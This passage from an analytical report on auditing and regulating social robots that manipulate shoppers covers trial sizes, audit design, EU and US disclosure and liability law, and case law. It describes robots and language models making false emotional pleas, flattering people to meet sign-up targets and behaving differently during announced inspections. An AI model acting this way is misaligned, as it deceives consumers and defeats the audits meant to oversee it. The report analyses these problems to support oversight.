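| 10% and 15% | About 690 | 14 days | Less than two hours |
| 10% and 11% | About 14,750 | 295 days | 3 days |

So the chain could measure in three days an effect that would take most of a year to detect with a single robot. An outsider can't run the trial, because only someone who controls the robot can switch the cue off at random. Comparing sign-ups before and after an update is a weaker substitute, because other things may have changed too. Outsiders may notice a plea that doubles sign-ups, but they will miss small effects unless the operator cooperates.

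Small trials can also give false reassurance. With 200 visitors in each group, a trial has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. An operator could run such a trial, find no statistically significant effect and announce that its robot doesn't influence anyone. An auditor should therefore ask how large an effect the trial could have detected. Trials need somewhat more visitors than the formula gives, because families and friends tend to decide together.

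Carroll and colleagues warn that experiments that manipulate people are ethically problematic. This is less serious if the operator already uses the cue, since the trial then spares half the visitors. Inventing a new false plea for an audit would be much harder to defend.

Even a clear result would not prove manipulation, because an honest discount raises sign-ups too. Carroll and colleagues rate separating manipulation from persuasion or coercion as highly difficult in studies of real users, and all three may occur together. The auditor has to judge the cue itself, which is easier for a false plea than for a friendly voice. She should also read what the robot said to visitors who didn't get the plea, because a language model that still has a sign-up target might flatter them instead. The trial would then be comparing two kinds of pressure.

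### Why one audit is not enough

A single audit is useful only if the robot keeps behaving as it did during the audit. If the robot personalises its behaviour, the auditor may never see the version that other people get. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that companies may tailor messages to so many individuals that they can't monitor all the versions or recover them later. A tester with no purchase history would see how the robot treats strangers. The robot might treat a regular customer quite differently if it had access to her loyalty account. Testers could build up their own purchase histories, but this would take months.

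Software updates also make manipulation harder to detect. Suppose an authority can afford 150 visits a year, and the supplier updates the model every month. If the testers make all their visits in one month, they will probably catch a plea that occurs in one visit in 50, but they will learn nothing about the other 11 versions. If they spread the visits evenly, they can test each version about 12 times, which gives them roughly a one-in-five chance of catching such a plea in that version. It would be cheaper to make the integrator repeat a fixed set of test conversations after every update and keep the results for the authority to spot-check.

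A remote human controller can change tactics from one visitor to the next and may recognise a tester who returns. The auditor would have to examine staff scripts, training and bonuses instead of a model's prompt, because a commission on sign-ups gives a person much the same incentive as a reward gives a model. She would also need to know whether the software or an employee was in control at each moment, or she might blame the software for a sentence that an employee typed.

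Companies can also behave better during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A shop could similarly give its robot gentler instructions on the day of an announced inspection, so inspectors should combine announced visits with undercover ones.

### Audits so far

No published audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a social robot at work in a public place for manipulation. The closest study is *Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), which examined what companies claim about consumer social robots and what customers think of them. It found that companies vary widely in how, and how fully, they describe a robot's intelligent features and supposed benefits. These findings are useful for checking advertising, but they don't show how a robot treats a passer-by.

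In *User Perceptions of Deceptive Patterns in Social Robots*, a proposal for a student project at Heriot-Watt University, Axelsson notes that research on robots' deceptive patterns has been mainly theoretical or simulated. The project would involve programming a physical robot to use such patterns and studying whether they deceive people. This would be valuable groundwork for auditors, but they would still have to discover which patterns a robot was using, whereas the researchers would already know.

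Language models have received far more testing. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of test prompts for measuring dark patterns in language models, found such patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog*. Those models are now old, so the figure may not apply to models in today's robots, but suppliers and auditors can cheaply repeat this kind of test on each new version. *AI Watchdog* also describes ImpactBench, which uses simulated multi-turn conversations to examine effects on people as well as the model's replies. Multi-turn tests matter for sales robots because nagging and pleading appear only after a refusal.

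These tests leave out a robot's voice, face and movements, so they can't replace tests of the finished robot. But an integrator could use them to find out, before installing a model, whether it often pleads in text, which would make it a poor choice for a shop.

### Who has the legal power to look

The 2017 Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Regulation already gives consumer authorities in the EU most of the powers needed for undercover visits, inspections and log sampling. The network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net) calls the regulation the backbone of cross-border public enforcement in *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026). Officials can make test purchases, under a false identity if necessary, and inspect, take apart or test what they buy. They can also enter a trader's business premises, copy records and ask staff for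 explanations. They can demand relevant information from any person or company, so they should be able to obtain the integrator's instructions as well as the retailer's sales targets.

An official needs no special power to walk up to a robot and refuse a loyalty card. A false identity helps once the robot asks for a name and an email address. A randomised trial is more difficult, because the regulation doesn't expressly let an authority order a company to run an experiment, but a retailer under investigation might agree to run one to clear its name.

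The regulation applies to infringements that cross borders within the EU. If a local retailer's robot manipulates only local shoppers, the authority has to rely on national law, which may give it weaker powers. Authorities also differ in how much they use their powers. Euroconsumers' *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) criticizes wide gaps between active and passive national authorities, so one country's authority might investigate a robot that another country's would not.

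Consumer groups can prompt an investigation by sending an alert through the CPC system. BEUC's *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) says that the federation and its members had done this 11 times since 2020, in sectors such as gaming and aviation. Authorities don't have to update the groups that supply evidence, and Euroconsumers says companies can exploit this to obstruct private lawsuits. BEUC also wants a formal framework for consumer and data protection authorities to share confidential information and coordinate their investigations. This would help when a robot pleads for email addresses, since the authority that receives a complaint about the plea may not be the one that can investigate what happened to the data.

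The Commission can coordinate these investigations but can't enforce the rules itself. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the proposed new CPC Regulation would require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative to cooperate with authorities. The representative could help investigators get records from an American or Chinese supplier, if the duty covers companies that don't sell to consumers themselves. The Commission's proposed power to take on the largest cases itself would also let it examine a chain's robots across Europe in one investigation, which would make small effects much easier to detect.

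The AI Act relies on national market surveillance authorities, which have powers from general product law. They can carry out unannounced inspections, obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. They can also demand technical documents and, where necessary, access to software embedded in a product. But a talking robot's language model may run on the supplier's servers, and the supplier could then argue that it isn't embedded in the robot. The Act gives authorities additional access to training data and source code only for high-risk systems, and a sales robot that doesn't read emotions probably isn't one. The Act's ban on manipulation also requires significant harm, so an authority may see little reason to investigate a robot that collects email addresses.

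In the United States, the FTC can demand documents when it investigates a company, and it can order companies to report on their practices even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies that offer AI chatbots as companions, asking among other things how they make money from users' engagement. It could send similar orders to companies that supply sales robots, and their answers might include results from trials that no outsider could run.

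Independent researchers have much weaker rights. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms, but no similar rule covers robots in shops. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely let researchers monitor their systems, since the findings could damage the companies' reputations. A landlord or city could partly make up for this by admitting only robots whose operators agree to undercover tests and give an independent auditor access to their logs.

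## Is it enough to tell people what the robot is doing?

Disclosure is appealing partly because it is easy to check. An auditor needs only one visit to see whether a robot has a notice on its chest, but she may need 150 to catch a plea that it rarely makes. A sign or a spoken sentence also costs almost nothing and leaves each visitor free to decide whether to deal with the robot. Unlike a ban on faces and charming voices, disclosure lets people go on enjoying friendly robots.

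A good notice can also help someone complain later. If the robot in the walkway had named the retailer and mentioned its sign-up target, the visitor would have known whom to contact and might have doubted the plea. But the law requires much less disclosure than this.

### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems covered. Each new person must get the notice. A line in the manual, a beep or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is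 higher, with lower limits for small companies.

No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious to an average person, judged much as in EU consumer law. The European Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. It agrees that visible mechanical parts, such as a humanoid's exposed joints, make it more obvious that people are interacting with AI. But it says providers cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to a public that includes people, such as children, for whom this is less obvious. On that reading, nearly every talking robot in a shopping centre needs a notice, though a maker could argue in court that even a child can see that a metal robot is a machine.

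Article 50's duty to disclose AI does add something, because a robot doesn't necessarily run on AI. A visitor can't see whether its words come from a language model or from an employee in another city. Article 50 requires that she be told if they come from a model, but not if they come from an employee.

A robot could comply with Article 50 by saying "I'm an AI assistant, and I'll be in trouble unless you sign up." It would have truthfully disclosed that it is an AI, but its plea would still mislead the listener about what happens if they refuse. The Commission stresses that complying with the article does not make a system's use lawful, so consumer law would still apply to the plea.

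According to one passage in the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or concluding contracts, should also disclose whom they are acting for. A robot that enrols people in a loyalty scheme is arguably such an agent, and the retailer's name would help a visitor more than the word "AI". But Article 50 itself doesn't include this, so a court might not require it.

### Notices about reading faces

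The deployer, which in the walkway is the retailer, has a separate duty. If the robot infers emotions from people's faces or voices, the retailer must tell everyone exposed to the system that it is operating. The same duty applies to systems that use biometric data to sort people into categories such as age groups, so a recorder that logged visitors' estimated ages would probably also need a notice.

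The Act's high-risk rules for emotion recognition don't apply until December 2027, so until then the notice is the main protection the Act gives a shopper whose face a robot reads. That protection is weak because, according to the European Commission, the Act does not require the deployer to give reasons. A sign saying "This robot detects emotions" would be enough, even if the robot used a shopper's expression to choose when to ask for her email address. Data protection law can require the retailer to disclose that purpose.

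The position of the notice matters too. The Commission's example is a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras sort visitors by age. A shopping centre could also put signs at its entrances, but a label on the robot's chest would come too late for anyone whose face the camera can scan from across the walkway.

### American state laws

California's bot law is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so sell them something or influence their vote. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains that a bot is an "automated online account". The law therefore almost certainly doesn't cover a robot that talks to shoppers in a mall. It also requires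 intent to mislead, and an operator whose robot looks like a robot probably isn't trying to hide that it is artificial. A bill to widen the law, the California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), kept the restriction to websites and digital applications, and a committee held it back in August 2025.

More recent state laws mostly concern companion chatbots. California's has applied since January 2026 to systems that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Washington's takes effect in January 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Such a law might conceivably cover a shop robot that remembered its regular customers, but probably not one that treats everyone as a stranger.

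Texas's AI disclosure law comes closest to covering robots in public places. Since January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has required government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even when this is obvious. The state's definition of AI includes systems that can influence physical environments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA*, so the law probably covers a talking robot in an agency's lobby. But the duty applies only to government agencies and health care, according to Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*, so it leaves out shops. No state seems to have passed a disclosure law specifically for physical robots, though the many recent AI bills could include one.

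### Why informed people may still give in

Berzuk and colleagues doubt that even a full explanation would be enough. They start from informed consent, the standard in medicine and research, which requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to choose it freely. They argue that social robots interfere with both.

People understand the robot less well because its design suggests feelings and social understanding that it lacks. They also choose less freely because its face, gaze and movement trigger social responses that probably have biological roots. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults attribute feelings even to a moving stick. Knowing the facts doesn't stop these responses, just as filmgoers grow attached to characters they know are invented.

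Their most striking evidence is an experiment in which a robot pressed people to continue with a menial task. The researchers had told participants they could quit at any time, yet nearly half obeyed the robot despite repeated protests. Some said they obeyed because they believed a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. Knowing that they were dealing with a machine may have made it harder for these people to refuse, since arguing seemed pointless.

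This evidence is weaker than it first appears. People who volunteer for research may feel obliged to the researchers, but a shopper has no such obligation to a robot. The experiment, as Berzuk and colleagues describe it, also doesn't show whether uninformed people would have obeyed more often. And a feeling that persists despite what someone knows need not determine what they do. Filmgoers who cry over a character, for example, don't send the character money. Still, the argument shows that a company can't assume a notice has restored a visitor's free choice.

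Berzuk and colleagues also draw a parallel with bars. Canadian courts have held that a business that profits from selling alcohol must take steps to keep its customers safe, because drink lowers their inhibitions. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that companies that use a robot's social behaviour to lower people's guard should likewise be held accountable in proportion to the risk. A shopper charmed by a robot is far less impaired than a drunk customer, so the duty should be lighter, but the principle seems sound. Under it, the retailer would have to remove the false plea instead of adding a warning to it.

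### What labels do to trust and compliance

Telling people they are dealing with a machine can matter a great deal when they would otherwise take it for a human. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had a chatbot make sales calls for a financial services company. When it disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%. The drop was smaller if the chatbot disclosed this later or if the customer had more experience with AI. Far more people have experience with AI now, so the effect may have shrunk.

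A robot's label would probably have less effect than the one in the phone calls, because shoppers can already see that they are dealing with a machine.

Labels may even increase trust. Krook (2025) refers to growing evidence of this in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a legal analysis of therapeutic chatbots, and argues that people can bond emotionally with a chatbot they know is artificial. He also cites a study in which some users still took a chatbot for a human after it had been explicitly identified as a chatbot. One possible reason for the extra trust is that people tend to see algorithms as less biased than humans, as Berzuk and colleagues discuss. If so, labelling a robot could make its false pleas more believable.

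There is little evidence from studies of robots. In the Boston museum study, showing visitors the hidden operator did not reduce donations, but that disclosure concerned a human, not AI. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* discusses an experiment in which a NAO robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it said that its computer vision system had counted the beans. A robot's claims about its feelings may therefore matter more than a reminder that it is a machine, although the two statements also differed in other ways.

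It is also unclear how much repetition helps. China's planned ethics standard would have humanoids remind people constantly that they are robots. The European Commission thinks one prominent notice is usually enough, but expects periodic reminders where people are vulnerable, may become attached or could easily be misled, as with financial advice. It warns that people can stop noticing messages they see too often ("banner blindness").

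Researchers could test notices in a real shopping centre by randomly varying what the robot says before its plea. Some visitors would hear no notice, some would hear "I'm an AI", and others would hear "The shop wants more sign-ups, and nothing happens to me if you say no." The last notice seems the most likely to reduce sign-ups because it contradicts the plea, so retailers have the least reason to give it voluntarily.

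### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

A yes-or-no label treats a robot that says "I'm only a machine" the same as one that says "I'm an AI and I'll miss you." *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a self-described preliminary draft, grades systems by what they claim about themselves. A system may claim to be humanlike, then also to have agency (goals of its own), and then also to have selfhood (feelings or a lasting identity). The shop robot's lines in the table are invented.

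| Level | What the robot claims | What a shop robot might do or say | When the framework might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing human | Show an arrow to the exit | Delivery robots, vacuum cleaners |
| 1: transparent | Humanlike features, but it says it is a machine | "I'm just a robot. This shop has a loyalty scheme." | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | Agency as well, without correcting the impression | "I'm hoping to find ten new members today." | Only for a strong reason, such as helping children learn |
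| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | "I'll be sad if you don't join." | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

The levels are useful because a landlord or an auditor can apply them to a transcript. Article 50 has no such rule, but a lease could, for example, allow only Level 1, and a single sentence about the robot being sad would then breach the lease.

But the levels measure how much like a person the robot claims to be, not how hard it pushes people. The framework puts the cleaning robot's appeal to pity at Level 2, and the plea about being in trouble would probably go there too. It puts a cleaning robot's joke about wanting to party with someone afterwards at Level 3, though few people would feel pressured by that. A robot that truthfully announced its sales target in the first person could also rank as more deceptive than a Level 1 robot that lied about how many pans were left.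 So an auditor would need to check the robot's facts as well as its level.

The framework also assumes explicit consent at every level, ideally through a conversation about who is involved, what the system is trying to achieve and which methods it may use. That is sensible for an exercise coach that someone will use for months, but impractical for a robot in a walkway, where the conversation would take longer than the encounter.

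### Children, people with dementia and passers-by

The European Commission wants notices that children can understand, but a small child can't read a sign, and hearing "I'm an AI" may mean little to her. Even if she understands the notice, it might not protect her. The children who conformed to the group in the line-judging experiment could see that its members were robots. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that children regard robots as friends and tell them secrets they would keep from an adult. A parent can read or hear the notice for a child, but in a shop the robot may reach the child first. A rule that robots must not ask unaccompanied children for personal details would be more reliable than a notice.

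Even in research, people with dementia are not always told that the robot is a robot. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies with 558 participants. Only seven described how staff or researchers first introduced the robot. In four of those it was clearly called a robot, in two its nature was left open, and in one a caregiver presented it much like a human baby. Thirteen studies reported what helpers said about the robot during the sessions, and in five of these the helpers kept up the illusion that it was alive, for instance by saying that it loved the person. None of the 26 reported a debriefing afterwards, though some researchers may have held one without mentioning it.

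Keeping up an illusion can be kind. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her that he was going shopping. Carers can defend such lies because they know the person and act for her benefit. Neither reason applies to a robot collecting email addresses in a hospital lobby. Someone with dementia may also have forgotten the notice about what the robot is doing by the time it asks for an address.

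Passers-by may be gone before they have taken in a notice. By the time a robot has called out to a commuter and explained that it is an AI, it already has her attention. If the robot only films her, the duty to disclose AI doesn't apply, because the European Commission does not count passive data collection as interaction. Article 50 would then entitle her to a notice only if the system read her emotions or sorted her into a category, though data protection law may require one for the filming. Even a perfect notice gives her little choice if the robot stands on the only route to her train. She would gain more from a rule that robots may not call out to people or read their faces unless those people stop to talk.

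## Could an affected person obtain a remedy?

Suppose the visitor in the walkway typed in her email address on 10 October. A month later, a neighbour who heard the same plea tells her that nothing happens to the robot if people refuse. She wants the shop to stop using the plea, delete her details and perhaps pay her compensation. EU law gives her five main routes to a remedy, though lawmakers didn't design any of them specifically for robots that plead with people.

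### Complaining to a consumer authority

The visitor can report the retailer to her national consumer authority without a lawyer and without proving that she lost anything. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority or court can require a trader to prove that a factual claim was accurate, and can treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate. The retailer would then have to show that the robot did get into trouble. Someone would still have to show that the robot made the claim, but the authority can demand the logs.

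The visitor usually can't make the authority act, and the authority has to weigh her complaint about an email address against complaints about fraud. If it does act, it can stop the practice and perhaps fine the retailer, but the fine doesn't go to her.

The visitor would normally have to sue to get money. Since 2022, the Directive has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or the end of a contract. A shopper who bought a pan because the robot falsely called it the last one could use these remedies to get her money back. But the visitor can already leave the loyalty scheme for free, and would struggle to say how much she had lost.

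### Complaining under the AI Act

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no specific interest in the matter. A visitor who walked past the robot, a shop assistant or a rival retailer could therefore also complain.

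The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance, but the Act gives the complainant no compensation. Lawmakers assumed that EU and national law already provided effective remedies, according to *Recital 170* of the Act's preamble.

A visitor's complaint about manipulation would probably fail because the ban requires significant harm. The visitor would have a better chance if the robot had also failed to disclose that it was an AI, since the duty to disclose does not depend on harm. But adding a notice would correct only that failure and would not stop the robot's plea.

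### Suing the maker

The new Product Liability Directive gives the visitor no claim, but its rules on evidence do more than most to help an individual against a technology company. A better example for examining those rules is a man with dementia who developed an anxiety disorder, diagnosed by his doctor, after a robot frightened him in a hospital lobby.

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an affected person must prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once they have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence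 were a log full of codes.

The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the robot is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. Even after evidence is disclosed, the claimant may still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, for instance because the technology is so complex. He then has to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

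These rules would help him much less if the hospital held the log. The Directive does not normally make operators liable, so the hospital would not be a defendant required to disclose evidence, although national procedure may offer another way to get the log. Disclosure also cannot help if the robot never recorded the encounter. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but a recorder that overwrites its oldest entries may erase the record of the encounter within days.

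The claimant must also persuade the court that the robot lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and the maker may reply that it worked as designed. A robot already in use in October remains covered by the 1985 directive, which has none of these disclosure rules or presumptions.

### Asking what the shop holds

Data protection law is most likely to help the visitor, because the retailer holds her email address. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can tell the retailer to stop using the address for marketing, and it must comply. She can also ask it to delete the address. If she requests a copy of her personal data, the retailer must normally provide it within a month. The copy might include the plea if the retailer stored the conversation with her details.

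This may be her cheapest way to get evidence, but it conflicts with the privacy safeguards for recorders. An operator that has removed names from the log may be unable to tell which conversation was hers.

If the retailer refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, which must update her within three months. The retailer has to show that it collected her data lawfully, fairly and transparently. In their guidelines on deceptive design in social media, European data protection authorities treat "emotional steering" as a possible breach of these principles. The robot's plea looks similar, though the retailer would answer that she knew what she was joining.

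She can also sue for compensation, including for distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to be serious. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for losing control of data that strangers had scraped from Facebook. The visitor's case is weaker because she gave the shop her address herself.

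Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the emotionally engaging chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, according to a 2026 report on companion chatbots by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC. Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did too little to check users' ages. None of these faults was manipulation, so a company could correct them all and still have a manipulative product.

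### Joining a collective action

Under a 2020 EU directive on representative actions, approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, can sue traders on behalf of many people. These bodies can seek an order to stop a practice without having to prove that anyone lost money or that the trader was at fault. They can also seek compensation, and national law determines whether consumers have to sign up to benefit.

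The rules on evidence suit cases involving robots well. Once the organisation has produced the evidence reasonably available to it, the court can order disclosure from the defendant or a third party. Such an order could cover the integrator's instructions and the model supplier's records as well as the retailer's sales figures. A consumer authority's final decision can also serve as evidence, so the visitor's earlier complaint might help a later lawsuit.

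| Route | Who may use it, and against whom | What someone must show | Source of evidence | What the visitor could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer authority | Any consumer, against the retailer | An unfair practice; no proof of loss | The authority's powers; the retailer must back up its factual claims | An end to the plea |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone, against the provider or retailer | For manipulation, likely significant harm | The authority's powers | Nothing personally |
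| Product liability claim | An injured person, against the maker or another liable supplier | Defect, damage and causal link, with some presumptions | Court-ordered disclosure by the defendant | Nothing, as she has no covered damage |
| Data protection complaint or claim | The person whose data it is, usually against the retailer | Unlawful or unfair processing; actual damage for compensation | Her own data request; the authority's powers | Deletion, and possibly a small sum |
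| Collective action | An approved organisation, against the retailer or another trader | An infringement; loss as well for compensation | Court-ordered disclosure, including by third parties | An end to the plea, and possibly a small sum |

### Why so few people would get that far

The visitor found out only because her neighbour happened to mention the robot. Even a good remedy does not help people who never suspect manipulation, unless an authority or organisation acts without waiting for a complaint.

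People who do find out have little reason to pursue a remedy, because filling in a complaint form could take longer than the encounter did. None of the five routes has an obvious way to compensate someone for two lost minutes, although the European Commission recognises that such losses add up. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time.

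The visitor also bought nothing, so the retailer can dispute whether consumer law applies. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that under the Commission's proposal, continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision, which may help the visitor a little. A court might extend that idea to someone who keeps talking to a robot, though the examples concern online services.

The Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. An affected person may feel foolish or annoyed, but that is not a medically recognised injury. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC go too far when they write that product liability law excludes psychological harm altogether, but they are right that most of the distress a manipulative machine causes would not qualify.

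Finally, the companies hold the logs. An authority or consumer organisation has ways to get them, but the visitor can demand little beyond her own data.

Collective action deals best with the problem of small losses. In the earlier example, a chain with a hundred robots gained about 36,500 extra sign-ups a year from a false plea. Compensation of €5 for each would come to €182,500, which might justify one lawsuit, although no individual would sue for €5. The membership list would identify everyone who joined, and the log could show which of them had heard the plea, but nobody could tell which of those people would have joined anyway.

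### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to the Council of the European Union, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims for damage caused by AI. It would have complemented product liability law by covering operators as well as makers, and any type of damage that national law recognised, which could include financial loss.

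It would have allowed courts, in some cases, to presume that a company's breach of a relevant duty of care led to the AI's harmful output, so a claimant who proved the breach would not have had to prove that link. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

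The proposal's withdrawal made very little difference to the visitor. The disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, which the shop's robot probably isn't, and she would still have had no real loss to claim for. It matters more to someone whom a bank's robot talked into expensive credit, because the presumption might have helped in a claim against the bank or the software supplier. Such a customer now has to rely on contract law, consumer law and national rules on fault, which differ between countries.

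### Hidden cameras in Canadian malls

No well-known judgment or fine concerns manipulation by a physical robot, though a small local case could have gone unnoticed. The closest precedents involve machines that secretly analysed people's faces in public places.

In 2018, the landlord Cadillac Fairview ran face-analysis software in the electronic directories of 12 Canadian malls to estimate visitors' numbers, ages and genders, using cameras behind protective glass at the edges of the screens. This came to light by chance when someone posted a photo on Reddit of a screen displaying code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia concluded in their *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) that the landlord had collected sensitive biometric information without valid consent.

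Investigators visited the landlord and its supplier, interviewed staff and extracted records. They found about 5 million numerical representations of faces on one of the supplier's old servers, although the landlord had said that none remained after processing. Stickers at the entrances referred visitors to a 5,000-word privacy policy, which mentioned the practice in the middle. When the investigators asked for the policy at a guest services desk, the employee was confused.

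The landlord disputed the findings, but it had already stopped using the software and agreed to delete data it did not need for legal purposes. The commissioners declared the matter "well-founded and resolved" and imposed no penalty. The landlord refused to promise to ask for express opt-in consent if it ever used the software again.

Two shoppers then sought to bring a class action, but the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected it in *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025). The judge accepted that some of the privacy claims were legally arguable, but found no factual basis for them. She could not use the commissioners' report as proof of what it said, and the shoppers' technical expert had relied on that report without examining any source code, running system or server logs. The landlord's expert had tested the stored data and put the chance that people could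 identify themselves in it at "close to zero". The judge also saw no evidence of demonstrable harm.

The province's Court of Appeal upheld the decision in August 2026 (Mach 2026, *BCCA*). The lawyer Booth (2026) notes in *BC Court Of Appeal* that the court left the ruling on the commissioners' report in place. After the first judgment, a lawyer for the landlord said that class action lawyers would now need to invest in building their own case (Canadian Lawyer, *BC court won't certify class action*).

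The commissioners' finding would apply fairly well to a robot that secretly analyses faces, and it shows that a landlord can be responsible for data on a supplier's server. It would not apply to the robot's plea, because the directories were meant to count people, not persuade them. The failed lawsuit suggests that evidence and the small size of the harm could be obstacles to a claim. Two of its problems would be less serious in the loyalty scheme, because the retailer knows who signed up and EU rules let a consumer organisation use an authority's final decision as evidence.

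### Doors that read emotions in São Paulo

A Brazilian case over similar technology ended differently. ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo, installed advertising screens on platform doors in seven stations, with cameras that estimated passengers' gender, age and emotional reactions. Three individuals sued and lost, but the consumer organisation Idec brought a separate collective action, and the 37th Civil Court of São Paulo (2021) ruled largely in Idec's favour.

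The cases differed mainly in who had to prove what. ViaQuatro said its system only detected faces and produced anonymous statistics. The Brazilian court held that ViaQuatro had to prove this because it ran a public service, and noted that the company had not asked for an expert examination of the actual equipment. In Canada, the shoppers had to provide a factual basis for their claim that the landlord had recorded faces. The Brazilian court added that ViaQuatro would have broken the law even without recognising individuals, because it had used passengers' images commercially without telling them.

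The court ordered ViaQuatro not to collect such data without consent. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million, but the court awarded R$100,000 for harm to the public as a group, which does not require proof that any individual suffered. An appeal court raised this to R$500,000, payable to a public fund rather than to the passers-by, according to Idec (2023), and ViaQuatro could still appeal. Access Now puts the number of passers-by at around 350,000, so the award came to about R$1.40 per person.

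This case is closer to manipulation because the cameras measured people's reactions to advertising. The court also found a breach of passengers' right to protection from abusive commercial practices. But it did not decide whether the advertisements had influenced anyone unfairly. A private shop also might not face the same burden of proof as a public service.

### How far liability should go

SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC want the EU to adopt common no-fault liability rules for AI that ease the burden of proof and cover psychological damage. They also call for stronger collective actions, mandatory audits and the option of suspending harmful features. For online manipulation, they suggest the Digital Fairness Act could shift the burden of proof to the company. They were writing about companion chatbots, which people may use for months, so the case for no-fault liability is stronger for them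 than for a robot someone meets once.

The Canadian courts' reasoning supports a case against widening liability. Lawsuits use up scarce court time, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered a class action disproportionate when nobody had shown any harm. No-fault liability for persuasion could also make honest sellers liable, since a customer who regretted a purchase could blame a robot's charm. Companies might then pay for choices that people had made freely, or stop using friendly robots. A consumer authority can order a shop to stop manipulating customers at much lower cost than a lawsuit.

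American experience shows both the appeal and the danger of paying people without proof of harm. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but an Illinois law lets them claim $1,000 or more if a company collects their biometric data without written consent. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court allowed a mother to sue a theme park that had taken her son's thumbprint for a season pass, although she alleged no actual injury. This gave people a reason to complain, but in 2023 the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers over $17 billion for repeated fingerprint scans. The legislature limited such claims the following year.

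The objections are strong against large payments for small annoyances, but much weaker against shifting the burden of proof on facts that only the companies know. A retailer that keeps a log can easily show what its robot said and what target it had. If a retailer can't show this, a court could reasonably accept the visitor's account. When a false plea has reached thousands of people, a modest award to a public fund, as in São Paulo, would penalise the company without requiring anyone to trace everyone who heard it.
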